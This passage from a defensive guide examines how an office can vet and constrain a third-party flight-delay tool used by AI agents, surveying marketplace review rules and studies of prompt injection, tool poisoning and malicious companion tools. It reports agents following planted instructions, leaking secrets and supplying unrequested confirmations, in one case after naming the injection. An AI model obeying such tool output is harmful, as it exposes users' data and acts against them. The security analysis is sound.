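The office manager can pin the whole of the flight-delay wrapper. The best version to pin is the one that returns only whole numbers from −1 to 1,440, because the pin then preserves that limit as well. Someone reads the file, creates a lock file for it and for `requests`, installs everything once and switches off automatic updates. The definition is in the same file, so the pin covers it too. If the application already checks fingerprints, they provide a second check that nobody has replaced the file.

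When the company releases a new version, a reviewer can compare it with the approved one. A new argument, a different host or a missing range check would be easy to see in such a short file. Changes to `requests` take longer to read, and most offices will probably rely on other people's reviews because the library is so widely used.

If the company offers the tool only as a remote MCP server, the manager has no wrapper to pin. Fingerprints become the main control, but they work only if the application supports them or the office adds a program that does. The manager also loses the range check unless that program enforces it.

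A pinned wrapper can stop working when the server changes. If the company began to send delays as hours and minutes, the number-only wrapper would visibly fail, returning −1 for every flight until the office approved a new version. But if the aviation service began to supply wrong departure times, the lock file and the fingerprint would still match, and an attested server would still pass its check. The employee who asked about flight XY204 would get a believable but wrong number of minutes.

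## What marketplaces check and when they check again

The office manager can't watch the flight-delay company's server, but a marketplace that lists the tool could partly make up for this by testing the service before listing it, testing it again later, and removing it if its answers went bad. Amazon faced this problem with its voice assistant, Alexa, years before the marketplaces for AI agents did, because outside developers write programs for Alexa and can run them on their own servers.

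### Alexa skills and the change after approval

Amazon's skills are programs for Alexa, not the folders of instructions, also called skills, that agents load. When someone asks an Alexa skill for a quote of the day, Amazon turns the speech into a structured request and sends it to the developer's server, and Alexa reads the server's answer aloud. Before listing a skill, Amazon checks that its basic functions match its description and that its server rejects requests that don't come from Amazon.

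*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, published by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues in February 2021, reported that a skill had to repeat Amazon's full certification if its developer changed its settings or the phrases it recognised, but not if the developer changed the code on the server. The researchers tested this with their own trip-planning skill, which did not ask for a phone number during review. After Amazon approved it, they changed the server code so that the skill asked for one, supposedly to text the itinerary to the user. They collected no user data and reported their findings to Amazon.

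The study also gathered the pages for 90,194 distinct skills in Amazon's stores in seven countries. These pages list names, permissions and privacy policies, so they do not show how many developers had changed their servers after approval. The researchers also looked for skill squatting, in which a developer imitates another skill's name so that Alexa opens the wrong one. They found no substantial malicious abuse, and most of the imitators were developers copying their own skills to make them easier to reach. This result concerns names and is not evidence about hidden changes on servers.

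Amazon rejected the criticism. A spokesperson told Threatpost (2021) that the company continually monitors live skills for potentially malicious behaviour, and that it blocks offending skills during certification or quickly deactivates them.

### What Amazon's monitoring caught

Three years later, in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested that claim. They published three harmless skills, then changed the servers so that the skills asked for personal information without a reason. Amazon took seven days to remove all three. Five more skills, each asking for a different kind of personal information, lasted about a week. The researchers then published another five that asked for the same kinds of information, but for purposes that fitted what the skills did. All five stayed in the store, although none had declared the permissions that Amazon's documentation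 requires. Amazon's testers apparently cared more about whether a request made sense than about whether the developer had declared the permissions for it.

The researchers inferred from their server logs that Amazon tested each new skill at intervals for some weeks and then stopped. Amazon's testers repeated common requests, which exposed some skills that misbehaved only occasionally. Other test skills got through, and one stayed in the store for months until the researchers withdrew it. Le and colleagues describe the monitoring as new to Amazon's vetting, though Amazon had already mentioned it to Threatpost in 2021. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* also sets conditions for a developer's server, such as a valid, trusted certificate, which protects the connection but doesn't stop the developer from changing the server's answers.

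To see how common unjustified requests were, Le and colleagues collected sample conversations with 54,587 skills from the US store in January 2023. Of these, 637 asked for personal information by voice, and 141 (0.26% of the sample) did so with neither a declared permission nor a reason in their description. Most of the 141 (107 skills) asked for a name, which may be clumsy design. The figures don't show whether the skills had asked from the start or only after approval. The study's closest example of a real skill changing is a customer's complaint that a bartending skill used to work properly but had begun to ask for a phone number.

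The researchers proposed a monitor inside Alexa's cloud service that would read each answer before it reached the user. If a skill asked for personal information, the monitor would check for a declared permission, then for a reason in the skill's description. If it found neither, it would warn the user before passing on the question. In a trial on 1,000 skills, it added an average delay of 0.09 seconds. Because the monitor sees the answers that users actually receive, a developer gains nothing by making the server behave well only for testers. But it recognises only requests for personal information, so it would miss a false report of a flight delay, and it relies on a description that the developer wrote.

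To get a phone number, an Alexa skill has to ask a person, who may refuse or leave an angry review, whereas an agent with access to the staff's email could supply the number without anyone knowing it had been requested.

### Current rules for agent tools

OpenAI runs one directory for ChatGPT and Codex. Its entries, called plugins, can contain skills, a connection to a remote MCP server, or both. For a plugin with a server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should not act. The developer must also supply a test account if the service needs a login, but does not have to submit the server's source code. Reviewers use the live service, and wrong results in the test cases are a common reason for rejection.

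After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day and compares its tool definitions with the published ones. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, tools that the developer has deleted disappear from the list at once, and new ones stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If a definition has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes. So if the flight-delay company added an argument for the traveller's name, agents would not see it until it passed OpenAI's checks. This works much like a fingerprint, except that OpenAI's software, not the office, decides whether to accept the change.

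The company could still change the program on its server, and the delays it reports, without any scan or new submission. OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not of the server's program, and it warns developers that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. While OpenAI holds back an update, the model may be reading an old definition of a tool that already behaves differently.

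The daily scan also lets developers change a tool's definition without a new submission if the new definition passes the automated checks. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI used to lock the list of tools when the developer submitted it, although calls already went to the live server.

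Anthropic treats remote servers and files differently. When a developer submits a remote MCP server, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. If a connector seems especially useful, Anthropic may select it for "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. Anthropic warns that the Verified label is not a security audit and that the tools can change after the review. Its description of the label has become more cautious. In June 2026, *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", whereas the current text refers to quality and compatibility.

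A developer can change a connector's tools by updating the server, without resubmitting the connector to Anthropic. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review". The current instructions omit that phrase, and the Anthropic directory policy mentions ongoing reviews without giving a timetable. Anthropic measures each connector's errors and response times every day, but a server that promptly returns a false delay would do well on both measures.

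Anthropic's rules for plugins, which consist of files in a GitHub repository, are much stricter. Anthropic runs a security scan on each new version before it can go live, and holds some versions until a person has read them. By default, a reviewer publishes every version. If a new version fails, users keep the last one that passed. If a plugin contained a flight-delay wrapper, any change to the wrapper would trigger a new scan, but the company could change the server behind it every hour without triggering one.

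The official MCP Registry checks less, because it is meant as a shared source for other catalogues. It stores each server's name, version and location, but not its code. When it launched in September 2025, its maintainers left security scanning to package registries and to the catalogues that draw on its entries. They said they would remove entries for spam, malicious code or impersonation when users reported them. An entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested the server.

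ClawHub examines a skill's whole package before adding the skill to its catalogue. An automated review combines the scanners' results into a verdict and produces a summary called a Skill Card. Koc and colleagues report that signing is still only a proposal. In their collection, about 10% of skills included code files, so for most skills the reviewer has mainly instructions to judge. OpenClaw tells users that a pass does not replace their own judgement. It also reports a skill's risk level separately from its audit result, since a harmless skill may need a lot of access.

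Outside firms supply the audits on skills.sh, and each audit has a date. In *connectors-list-available* (2026), Gen Agent Trust Hub passed a skill on 12 May 2026 after noting that it runs a program from the data company Airbyte and refers to the company's official download sources. The site's installer fetches skills from GitHub, where the files may have changed since the audit, so users should compare the audit's date with the date of the repository's latest change.

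| Marketplace | What it examines | Does it test the live service? | What leads to a new check | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugins | Package files, tool definitions and test results | Yes, with the developer's test cases | A daily scan of tool definitions, or a new package version | OpenAI can remove a plugin without notice, and the developer can appeal |
| Anthropic connectors | Tool definitions and listing details | Every tool, but only in Verified review | Some edits to the listing; no published timetable for the server | Anthropic can remove a connector at any time and for any reason |
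| Anthropic plugins | All files in the plugin's folder | Not as part of the plugin scan | Every new version | Installed copies stop getting updates and may disappear |
| MCP Registry | The entry and the publisher's right to its name | No | A report from a user | Maintainers can take down the entry |
| ClawHub | The skill's package | No | Publication of a new version | ClawHub can take down the skill |
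| skills.sh | The skill's files, through outside auditors | No | A new audit by one of those firms | Vercel can take down the listing, but installed copies remain |

None of these marketplaces requires the source code of a provider's remote service. Removing a tool from a marketplace also may not stop people from using it. Amazon can cut off a skill for everyone because all Alexa requests pass through Amazon. But when Anthropic removes a connector from its directory, the server keeps running, and anyone who has its address can add it as a custom connector. Removal also does not recover the flight numbers that the company has already received.

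### Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code

Google requires Chrome extensions in the current format, Manifest V3, to carry their executable logic in the package that the developer submits to the Chrome Web Store. With narrow exceptions, an extension may not load a script from a server or run text from a server as code. A developer who wants to add new logic has to submit a new package, which Google can review before users get it.

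Extensions may still fetch data. A flight-delay extension could request the length of a delay from the company's server, download an airline's logo, or read a settings file that switches on a feature already in the package. A reviewer of the package can therefore tell what the extension can do in the browser, but not whether the server's answers are true.

Data alone can change a product a great deal. *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe* (2025) uses the term "dynamic content" for any resource that could change a skill's responses without a change to its code. Amazon encourages developers to use such content because it keeps people coming back, and a skill that reports weather or train times could hardly work without it. Even if Amazon reviewed all of a skill's server code after each update, the review would not cover content that the skill loads later.

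Chrome's distinction between logic and data works because an ordinary extension does only what its programmer wrote, but an agent's model may follow instructions in a server's reply. Google's policy forbids developers to include a program in an extension that runs complex commands from a server, even if the commands arrive as data. An agent's model can already carry out such commands before anyone installs a tool.

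If a marketplace for agent tools copied Chrome's rule word for word, the four-line flight-delay wrapper would still comply, because it runs no remote code. For similar protection, the marketplace would have to require wrappers to reduce each reply to a form that cannot hold an instruction, as the number-only wrapper does. That rule would suit a flight-delay tool but exclude tools that search the web or read documents.

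Anthropic's directory policy has a narrower rule that forbids tools and skills from directing Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. On its face, this would have excluded AIR's landing-page skill, which sent the agent to an outside page for its installation steps. But the rule can't keep instructions out of a server's ordinary replies. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* requires each operation to be a separate tool with its own description, so a developer can't submit one general-purpose tool for review and let the server supply further operations later. This makes the daily scan of definitions more useful.

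### The costs and benefits of checking again

How much a repeated check helps depends on how often it runs and on what it can notice. Suppose that a marketplace checks a service every T days, and that a harmful change happens at a random moment between two checks. Suppose also that each later check has an independent chance q of noticing the change. The first check comes T/2 days after the change on average, and every miss adds another T days. On average, the change then stays live for:

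T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2) days

A flawless review every 30 days would leave the change live for 15 days on average. A daily scan with only a 10% chance of detecting it would leave it live for an average of 9.5 days. If the staff look up 2,000 flights a year, they would make about 82 lookups in 15 days and 52 in 9.5 days. A frequent, less thorough scan can therefore do better than an occasional careful review, provided each scan has some chance of detecting the problem.

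A scan that compares only tool definitions cannot detect a false delay. For that fault q is zero, so the marketplace would find nothing even if it ran the scan every minute. A monthly comparison with the airlines' own sites would be far more useful, but someone would have to design a similar test for every kind of tool in the directory.

Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If a directory lists 10,000 services and its daily scan wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff must handle ten false alarms a day. OpenAI reduces the harm by keeping the old definition live while it holds the new one, so a false alarm usually delays an update without shutting down the tool. The developer can appeal, but OpenAI pauses automatic updates to the server's tools until the appeal ends.

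Reviewing every change to the server's program would be slower still. If an airline changed its data format on a Friday, the flight-delay company could have a repair ready that evening, but its customers would get errors until a reviewer approved it. OpenAI gives developers no estimate of how long a review will take. The delay might be worth accepting for a tool that moves money or deletes records, but it is harder to justify for one that only reports flight delays.

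A marketplace can enforce such a review only if it controls the server. Le and colleagues point out that when a platform hosts a skill's code, it can hold back changes until they pass certification. The flight-delay company would then have to hand over its program, and probably the key to its aviation feed. Hosting the program would prevent unreviewed changes to it, but the feed would still supply new data every minute.

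### What identity and liability add

When a reviewer can't see a provider's code, it helps to know who the provider is. Amazon's early identity checks were unreliable. Lentzsch and colleagues published Alexa skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, none of which they represented. Amazon stopped them only when they tried Philips. NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon’s Alexa* (2021) reports that their recommendations included checking developers' identities.

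OpenAI now requires such a check for every person or business that publishes a plugin. For a remote server, it also gives the developer a code to publish at an address on the server's domain or a parent domain, to prove control of that domain. An impostor could not easily pass both checks in Postmark's name. But if somebody bought the flight-delay company a year later, neither check would reveal the sale.

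Anthropic relies more on what developers tell it. It asks for a company name, a website, a contact and a statement of who controls the service behind the connector. Its directory policy says developers must verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to. For plugins, Anthropic itself checks that the developer's GitHub account can make changes to the repository.

A verified provider can still be dishonest, but it has more to lose. Suppose the flight-delay company could earn an amount G by secretly selling its customers' queries. If c is the chance that someone finds out and L is what discovery would cost the company, in lost customers and legal claims, selling the queries is a bad bargain when:

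cL > G

An identity check raises L, the company's loss if caught, because the company can't easily return under a new name. It does less to raise c, the chance of being caught. If there is only a 2% chance that anyone discovers the sales, L has to be more than fifty times G, the gain from cheating, for honesty to be more profitable. Frequent false delays are easier to discover because employees would notice them at the airport. An identity check therefore protects better against bad answers than against secret record-keeping.

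The Anthropic directory terms give the office manager little protection. Developers promise that their software is lawful and agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from it. Anthropic may test the software at any time but accepts no obligation to monitor it. The terms include no promise of compensation for users.

A privacy policy can be more useful, because it is a public promise about what happens to data on the server. OpenAI requires each policy to state what personal data the provider collects, who receives it and how long the provider keeps it. But NC State reports that 23.3% of 1,146 Alexa skills that requested sensitive data had no privacy policy or one that was misleading or incomplete.

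The office manager could ask the flight-delay company for a contract that names the legal entity behind the service, limits how long it may keep queries and forbids it to sell them. The contract could also require the company to give notice before changing its data supplier, because neither the wrapper nor a daily scan of definitions would reveal such a change. The company could still break the contract without anyone noticing. But if the office learned that the company had sold its queries, it would have a claim against a named company, provided that company still existed and could pay.

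## Limiting what an unverified service can do

Suppose the office manager decides to use the flight-delay tool even though nobody outside the company that runs it knows what its server does. A contract may help after something goes wrong, but limits set beforehand can reduce the harm, and they work the same way whether or not the company is honest. The manager can restrict what the server receives and what the agent can do with the replies.

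### Limits on what goes out and what comes back

The company can keep anything the wrapper sends, so the wrapper should send only what the lookup needs. Two more lines would hold each request to the form of a flight number:

```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z0-9]{2}[0-9]{1,4}", flight_number):
    return -1
```

A booking reference that ends in four digits could still pass as a flight number. The application could also require the flight number to appear in the employee's question, but then employees couldn't ask "Is my flight late?" and have the agent find the number in a calendar. If all requests go through one office computer, the company receives a single network address and can't tell which employee asked.

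The number-only wrapper also keeps instructions in a reply from reaching the model. An office that uses a remote MCP server without a wrapper can't assume that its application does the same. In May 2026 guidance on MCP, the US National Security Agency warns that the protocol leaves software developers to validate structured data. Even a plain number needs checking if the agent passes it to another tool, such as one that rebooks flights. The ASSET Research Group, a security lab, recommends checking every value from one tool's output before using it in another tool's arguments, according to The Hacker News (2026).

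The tool should also be kept away from the office's secrets, for example by running the wrapper under a separate user account that has no access to documents or passwords. This does not stop the agent from passing on what it has learned from other tools. The NSA points out that an MCP client may share information freely among the servers connected to it, and that the protocol has no means of isolating them. A second agent whose only tool is the flight lookup could not leak the contents of the mailbox, because it would have no access to them.

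Under the general principle that Adam and colleagues call "least authority", each tool gets only the permissions that the user's request requires. They tested it by replaying recorded sessions of a coding agent under different protections. In one session, the user asked the agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. In the harmful variant, the file contained a secret key. A sandbox with one fixed policy let the key out because its network rule could not depend on the file's contents. In another session, the same sandbox blocked an edit that the user had requested to a settings file. Restrictions tailored to each call stopped all three harmful variants and allowed all three harmless ones.

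Three sessions can demonstrate the method but are too few to measure how well it works, and the prototype relied on being given the right policy for each call. The method also requires the tool's developer to build the restrictions into the tool's code, and a remote server would need attestation to show that it was running that code. The flight-delay company has given the office manager neither built-in restrictions nor attestation, so the office has to enforce restrictions on its own side.

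### What network rules and permissions achieve

A network rule can allow the wrapper to contact only the company's host. If a hijacked library tried to send documents to another address, the connection would fail. The rule does not limit what the wrapper sends to the permitted host. Adam and colleagues add that a single domain can contain addresses with very different effects, such as one for reading a social media post and one for publishing it.

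In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when users switch on such controls. They gave coding agents 23 tasks in which files, tools or web services contained misleading material. The agents all used the model GLM-5.2 and ran in six coding clients (applications that run an agent for programming work). A program then checked how much of the requested work each agent completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred.

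| Control | Attack effects, control off | Attack effects, control on | Work completed, control off | Work completed, control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Permissions for tool servers | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one client) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Automatic approval of actions | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

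Each control had its own tasks, so the rows are not comparable. Network isolation stopped nearly everything, but it also stopped legitimate work that needed the network. That lost work accounts for 161 of the 162 checks that the agents no longer passed. The flight-delay tool could not work without a network connection. A rule that permits one host would keep it working but would protect less than full isolation.

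Permissions for tool servers, which restrict the tools an agent may call, cut the effects of the attacks by about a third without reducing the amount of work completed. Some attacks still succeeded because the permitted tools could change protected data. A filter that checks for explicit signs of injection made little difference because the attacks in this benchmark resembled ordinary steps in the work.

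### Approval for sensitive actions

Automatic approval lets an agent act without asking for permission. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, turning it on more than tripled the attack effects. When it was off, a second model decided whether to approve each request, so the 29.2% result for that setting does not show how well people would have done.

The flight lookup is harmless enough to run without approval. The agent's other tools, such as those that send email, change a booking or delete a file, need a person's consent because a hostile reply could do damage only through them. Suppose the staff make 2,000 lookups a year and 40 of them lead to a rebooking. If the application asks about every call, people will see 2,040 requests, nearly all of them trivial, and will probably start clicking "allow" automatically. Asking only about rebookings reduces this to 40 requests, which people have some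 reason to read.

Tools that act on the outside world grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis of 177,436 public MCP tools cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

Many applications run tools without asking the user first. Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol can't enforce this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. The researchers then paired each of these 25 with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages or move money. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced approval. Including seven closed-source applications,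 judged from their documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%.

If every application asked the user before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%. Users would also be interrupted much more often. Among tools that a scanning program had flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The 5.4% also depends on truthful labels. Yao and colleagues assume an honest server, but the operator of a dishonest one could label a destructive tool as harmless.

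For the same reason, the confirmation has to come from the user's application, not from the tool. Some tools won't delete anything until the model sets a confirmation value. In tests with four development kits and five low-cost models, a planted instruction told the agent to delete an extra note. When a tool required confirmation but the instruction didn't mention it, the models supplied the value anyway in 127 of 169 attempts.

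An approval window also has to show what the user is approving. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven clients and found that the windows in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every argument, but that users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A user in a hurry could approve an email without seeing that it contained a password. The makers may have changed these windows since, and an office can check by having its agent prepare a long test message.

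### Experiments with malicious companion tools

An office may find it hard to judge what a tool needs when the tool claims to help another one. Li and colleagues tested malicious companion tools, each of which appeared to assist a genuine tool that the agent already used. Of the 281 real tools they had collected by March 2025, they used the 66 they could run without paid accounts or complicated preparation. There were 37 from LangChain and 29 from Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. For each tool, a program created a companion and gave an agent ordinary tasks.

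The companion hijacked the workflow of 50 of the 66 tools, meaning the agent called it just before or after the genuine tool. It collected data from the tasks of 48 tools and altered the results of 45. In one run, an agent looking up Netflix's share price queried Nike instead.

These counts include any tool that was attacked successfully in at least one of five rounds, so they measure how many tools were vulnerable, not how often an attack would succeed. Hijacking succeeded often. When the companion ran before the genuine tool, at least half of the hijacked tools in each framework were hijacked in all five rounds.

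The researchers then added four existing defences, one at a time, and repeated the attacks on ten of the tools. These are the average success rates when the companion ran before the genuine tool:

| Defence | What it does | Workflow hijacked | Data collected | Results altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 49% | 18% |
| AirGap | A model removes data that the task does not need from the arguments | 66% | 55% | 11% |
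| Tool filter | A model keeps only the tools that the task needs | 67% | 51% | 13% |
| Spotlighting | Markers around each tool response tell the model to ignore instructions inside it | 60% | 59% | 19% |
| Injection detector | A classifier searches tool responses for instructions | 77% | 50% | 20% |

Each hijacking rate comes from at most 50 attempts, so chance alone could move it by ten points or more. Some data-collection rates rose with a defence, which may also be chance. When the companion ran after the genuine tool, the data-collection rate rose from 46% without a defence to 61% with either the tool filter or the detector.

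The reasons for the failures are more informative than the exact rates. Spotlighting and the detector both guard against instructions in a tool's response, but the companions returned only data. AirGap let sensitive data through when it fitted the subject of the task, because the checking model classified it as necessary. The tool filter removed many of the companions, but sometimes the genuine tool too. For a question about share prices, it discarded both the companion and the search engine.

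AirGap's failure is a good reason to enforce the limit on arguments with ordinary code rather than a model. If a provider claimed that a flight lookup needed the traveller's home address to estimate the journey to the airport, a model might accept the claim. The pattern check on flight numbers would reject the address whatever reason the provider gave.

### Newer models and different clients

Li and colleagues mostly tested GPT-4o, now an old model. Two models that scored lower on a public ranking were harder to hijack. With the companion tool placed first, the hijacking rate was 75% for GPT-4o, 58% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Llama-4-Scout. The smallest model often made the calls in the wrong order, which caused the attack to fail. The researchers suspected that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable because it can follow the supposed connection between the two tools.

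Results from July 2026 show no such simple trend, at least for a related attack. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in 12 set-ups, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, against 45 attacks that mostly hid instructions in tool definitions. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call the attacker wanted, which happened in 22.9% of the valid runs. The rate was 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. In 12.1% of the successes, a planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's test server.

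Choosing one of the most resistant models would greatly reduce an office's risk. But the attacks came from published research, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it described the text as a prompt injection and still made the call. These rates also do not apply to a companion tool that returns only false data, because its response contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

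None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence, and nine of the 12 set-ups had nearly the same overall rate, between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on a server's information exactly as it arrives. The team behind the MCP development kit said that protection was the application's responsibility, and Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Whoever sets up the agent therefore has to supply the limits.

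Finished applications differ from one another much more than these frameworks do. In August 2026, The Hacker News reported tests in which the ASSET Research Group connected coding agents to a malicious MCP server. With GPT-5.4 as the model, Cursor leaked data in 90% of the tests, OpenAI's Codex CLI leaked data in 100%, and Claude Code leaked nothing.

The researchers used isolated projects with fake credentials and did not report a real intrusion. Their attack requires that the user has already connected the malicious server and that the agent has access to the files. The percentages apply to particular set-ups, and a score of 0% does not guarantee safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% throughout the published table, but in one test it withheld the obvious secrets and still sent private source code containing a working key.

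Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an attack's success depends partly on the client. With automatic approval switched off, the attacker achieved 81.7% of the intended effects in Codex CLI but 3.3% in Gemini CLI, although both ran GLM-5.2 and completed about 95% of the work. In Qwen Code the attacker achieved none of the effects, but the agent completed only half of the work. An office should therefore test the combination of model, client and settings its staff will use, on both real tasks and simulated attacks.

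### False answers that break no rule

A false but plausible report of a delay passes every limit described so far, and an employee asked to approve a rebooking would see a sensible reason for it. To catch the false report, someone has to compare the service's answer with another source.

A small function can do this, if the office has a second function that gets delays from the airline:

```python
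def checked_delay(flight_number: str) -> int:
    """Give a delay in minutes if two sources agree, or -1."""
    company = flight_delay(flight_number)
    airline = airline_delay(flight_number)
    if min(company, airline) < 0 or abs(company - airline) > 15:
        return -1
    return company
```

The function accepts a difference of up to 15 minutes, because honest sources update at different times. It returns −1 if the difference is larger or if either source returns no answer, and the employee must then check the departure board. Ordinary code should make the comparison, since a model might overlook a disagreement or explain it away.

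Suppose the company and the airline are each wrong about 1% of flights, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are wrong about the same flight is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

In 2,000 lookups a year, the staff would meet a case where both figures were wrong about once every five years, and the function would accept the answer only if the two wrong figures were also within 15 minutes of each other. The comparison also works against lies. If the company can't influence the airline's data and doesn't know when they are wrong, there is a 99% chance that the airline has the correct figure for any flight the company lies about.

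The calculation fails if the sources share a cause of error. Suppose the second source is a travel website that buys its data from the same aviation service as the flight-delay company, and that this service is wrong about 0.5% of flights. Both sources will then give the same wrong delay about ten times a year, and the function will accept it each time. Two websites with different names may also have the same owner, or one may copy from the other. A source that the tool recommends is a poor choice, because the company may control it.

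The airline's own site is not fully independent either, since the company's figures may come from the airline. That matters less here because the office manager mainly wants to know whether the company passes on the figures honestly, and comparing them with the airline's answers that. The comparison won't reveal a delay that the airline has not announced.

Even if the airline's site is reliable, the company's tool is useful because it covers every airline, while each airline's site covers only its own flights and may be slow or awkward to query. The agent could use the company's tool for routine questions and call `checked_delay` only when the answer would change someone's plans, for example before a rebooking or when the reported delay is over 30 minutes. False reports that a flight is on time would then go unchecked, so the weekly comparison of five random lookups is still worth doing.

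### What to record

If an employee misses a flight in June because of a false delay, someone may want to find out in July what the server replied. The repository won't help, because the wrapper's four lines are the same whatever the reply was. The server may answer differently by then or may have disappeared. The office has to save the evidence when each call happens:

- the full text of the tool definitions every time the application loads them, since a server like Deadbugz can change them between calls
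- each request, with its exact arguments, the time and the host that answered
- each response as it arrived, and separately what the wrapper passed to the model
- the agent's next actions, and who approved them
- the versions of the wrapper, its packages, the application and the model.

The office needs to log the original response because the number-only wrapper turns an instruction into −1. If the office logged only the −1, it would mistake an attack for a missing flight. The stored text could still be dangerous to an agent that read it later, so the log belongs where no agent can read or change it. The log will also contain private information, which is a reason to limit who can open it and how long the office keeps it.

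Applications may not record all this by themselves. The NSA notes that MCP includes only basic guidance on logging, and that many implementations keep no logs or very limited ones. It recommends keeping a record that lets an investigator trace a sequence of actions across sessions. Coding clients seem to do better. Zhu and colleagues confirmed some form of logging in 22 of 40 clients, 20 of which had it on by default. They could not determine whether most of the others keep logs.

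### When a service proves malicious

Suppose the log shows that the company's server sent an instruction aimed at the agent. The office can respond in this order:

1. Switch the tool off in every application and block the company's host on the network.
2. Copy the logs, the wrapper and the lock file before anyone uninstalls or updates anything.
3. Find the earliest suspicious definition or response. If the logs don't go back far enough, assume that the problem began on the day of installation.
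4. List everything the tool received since then, and replace any password or key that it received or that the agent could have read and passed on.
5. Review what the agent did after each suspicious response. This includes sent messages, mail-forwarding rules, bookings, and any notes the agent keeps between sessions, where an instruction could survive the removal of the tool.
6. Tell the employees concerned, the marketplace that listed the tool and, if personal data left the office, whoever the law requires.

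If the company might have a harmless explanation, such as someone else having tampered with an airline's remarks field, the office can ask for it after the second step. The office should keep the block in place until the company answers.

How long this work takes depends on the earlier limits. With the pinned number-only wrapper and the check on flight numbers, the fourth step produces a list of flight numbers, and the fifth is mostly a search for rebookings based on false delays. With the original four-line wrapper, the model read everything the server sent, so someone would have to go through months of email and calendar changes to find out whether the agent had followed any instructions from the server.
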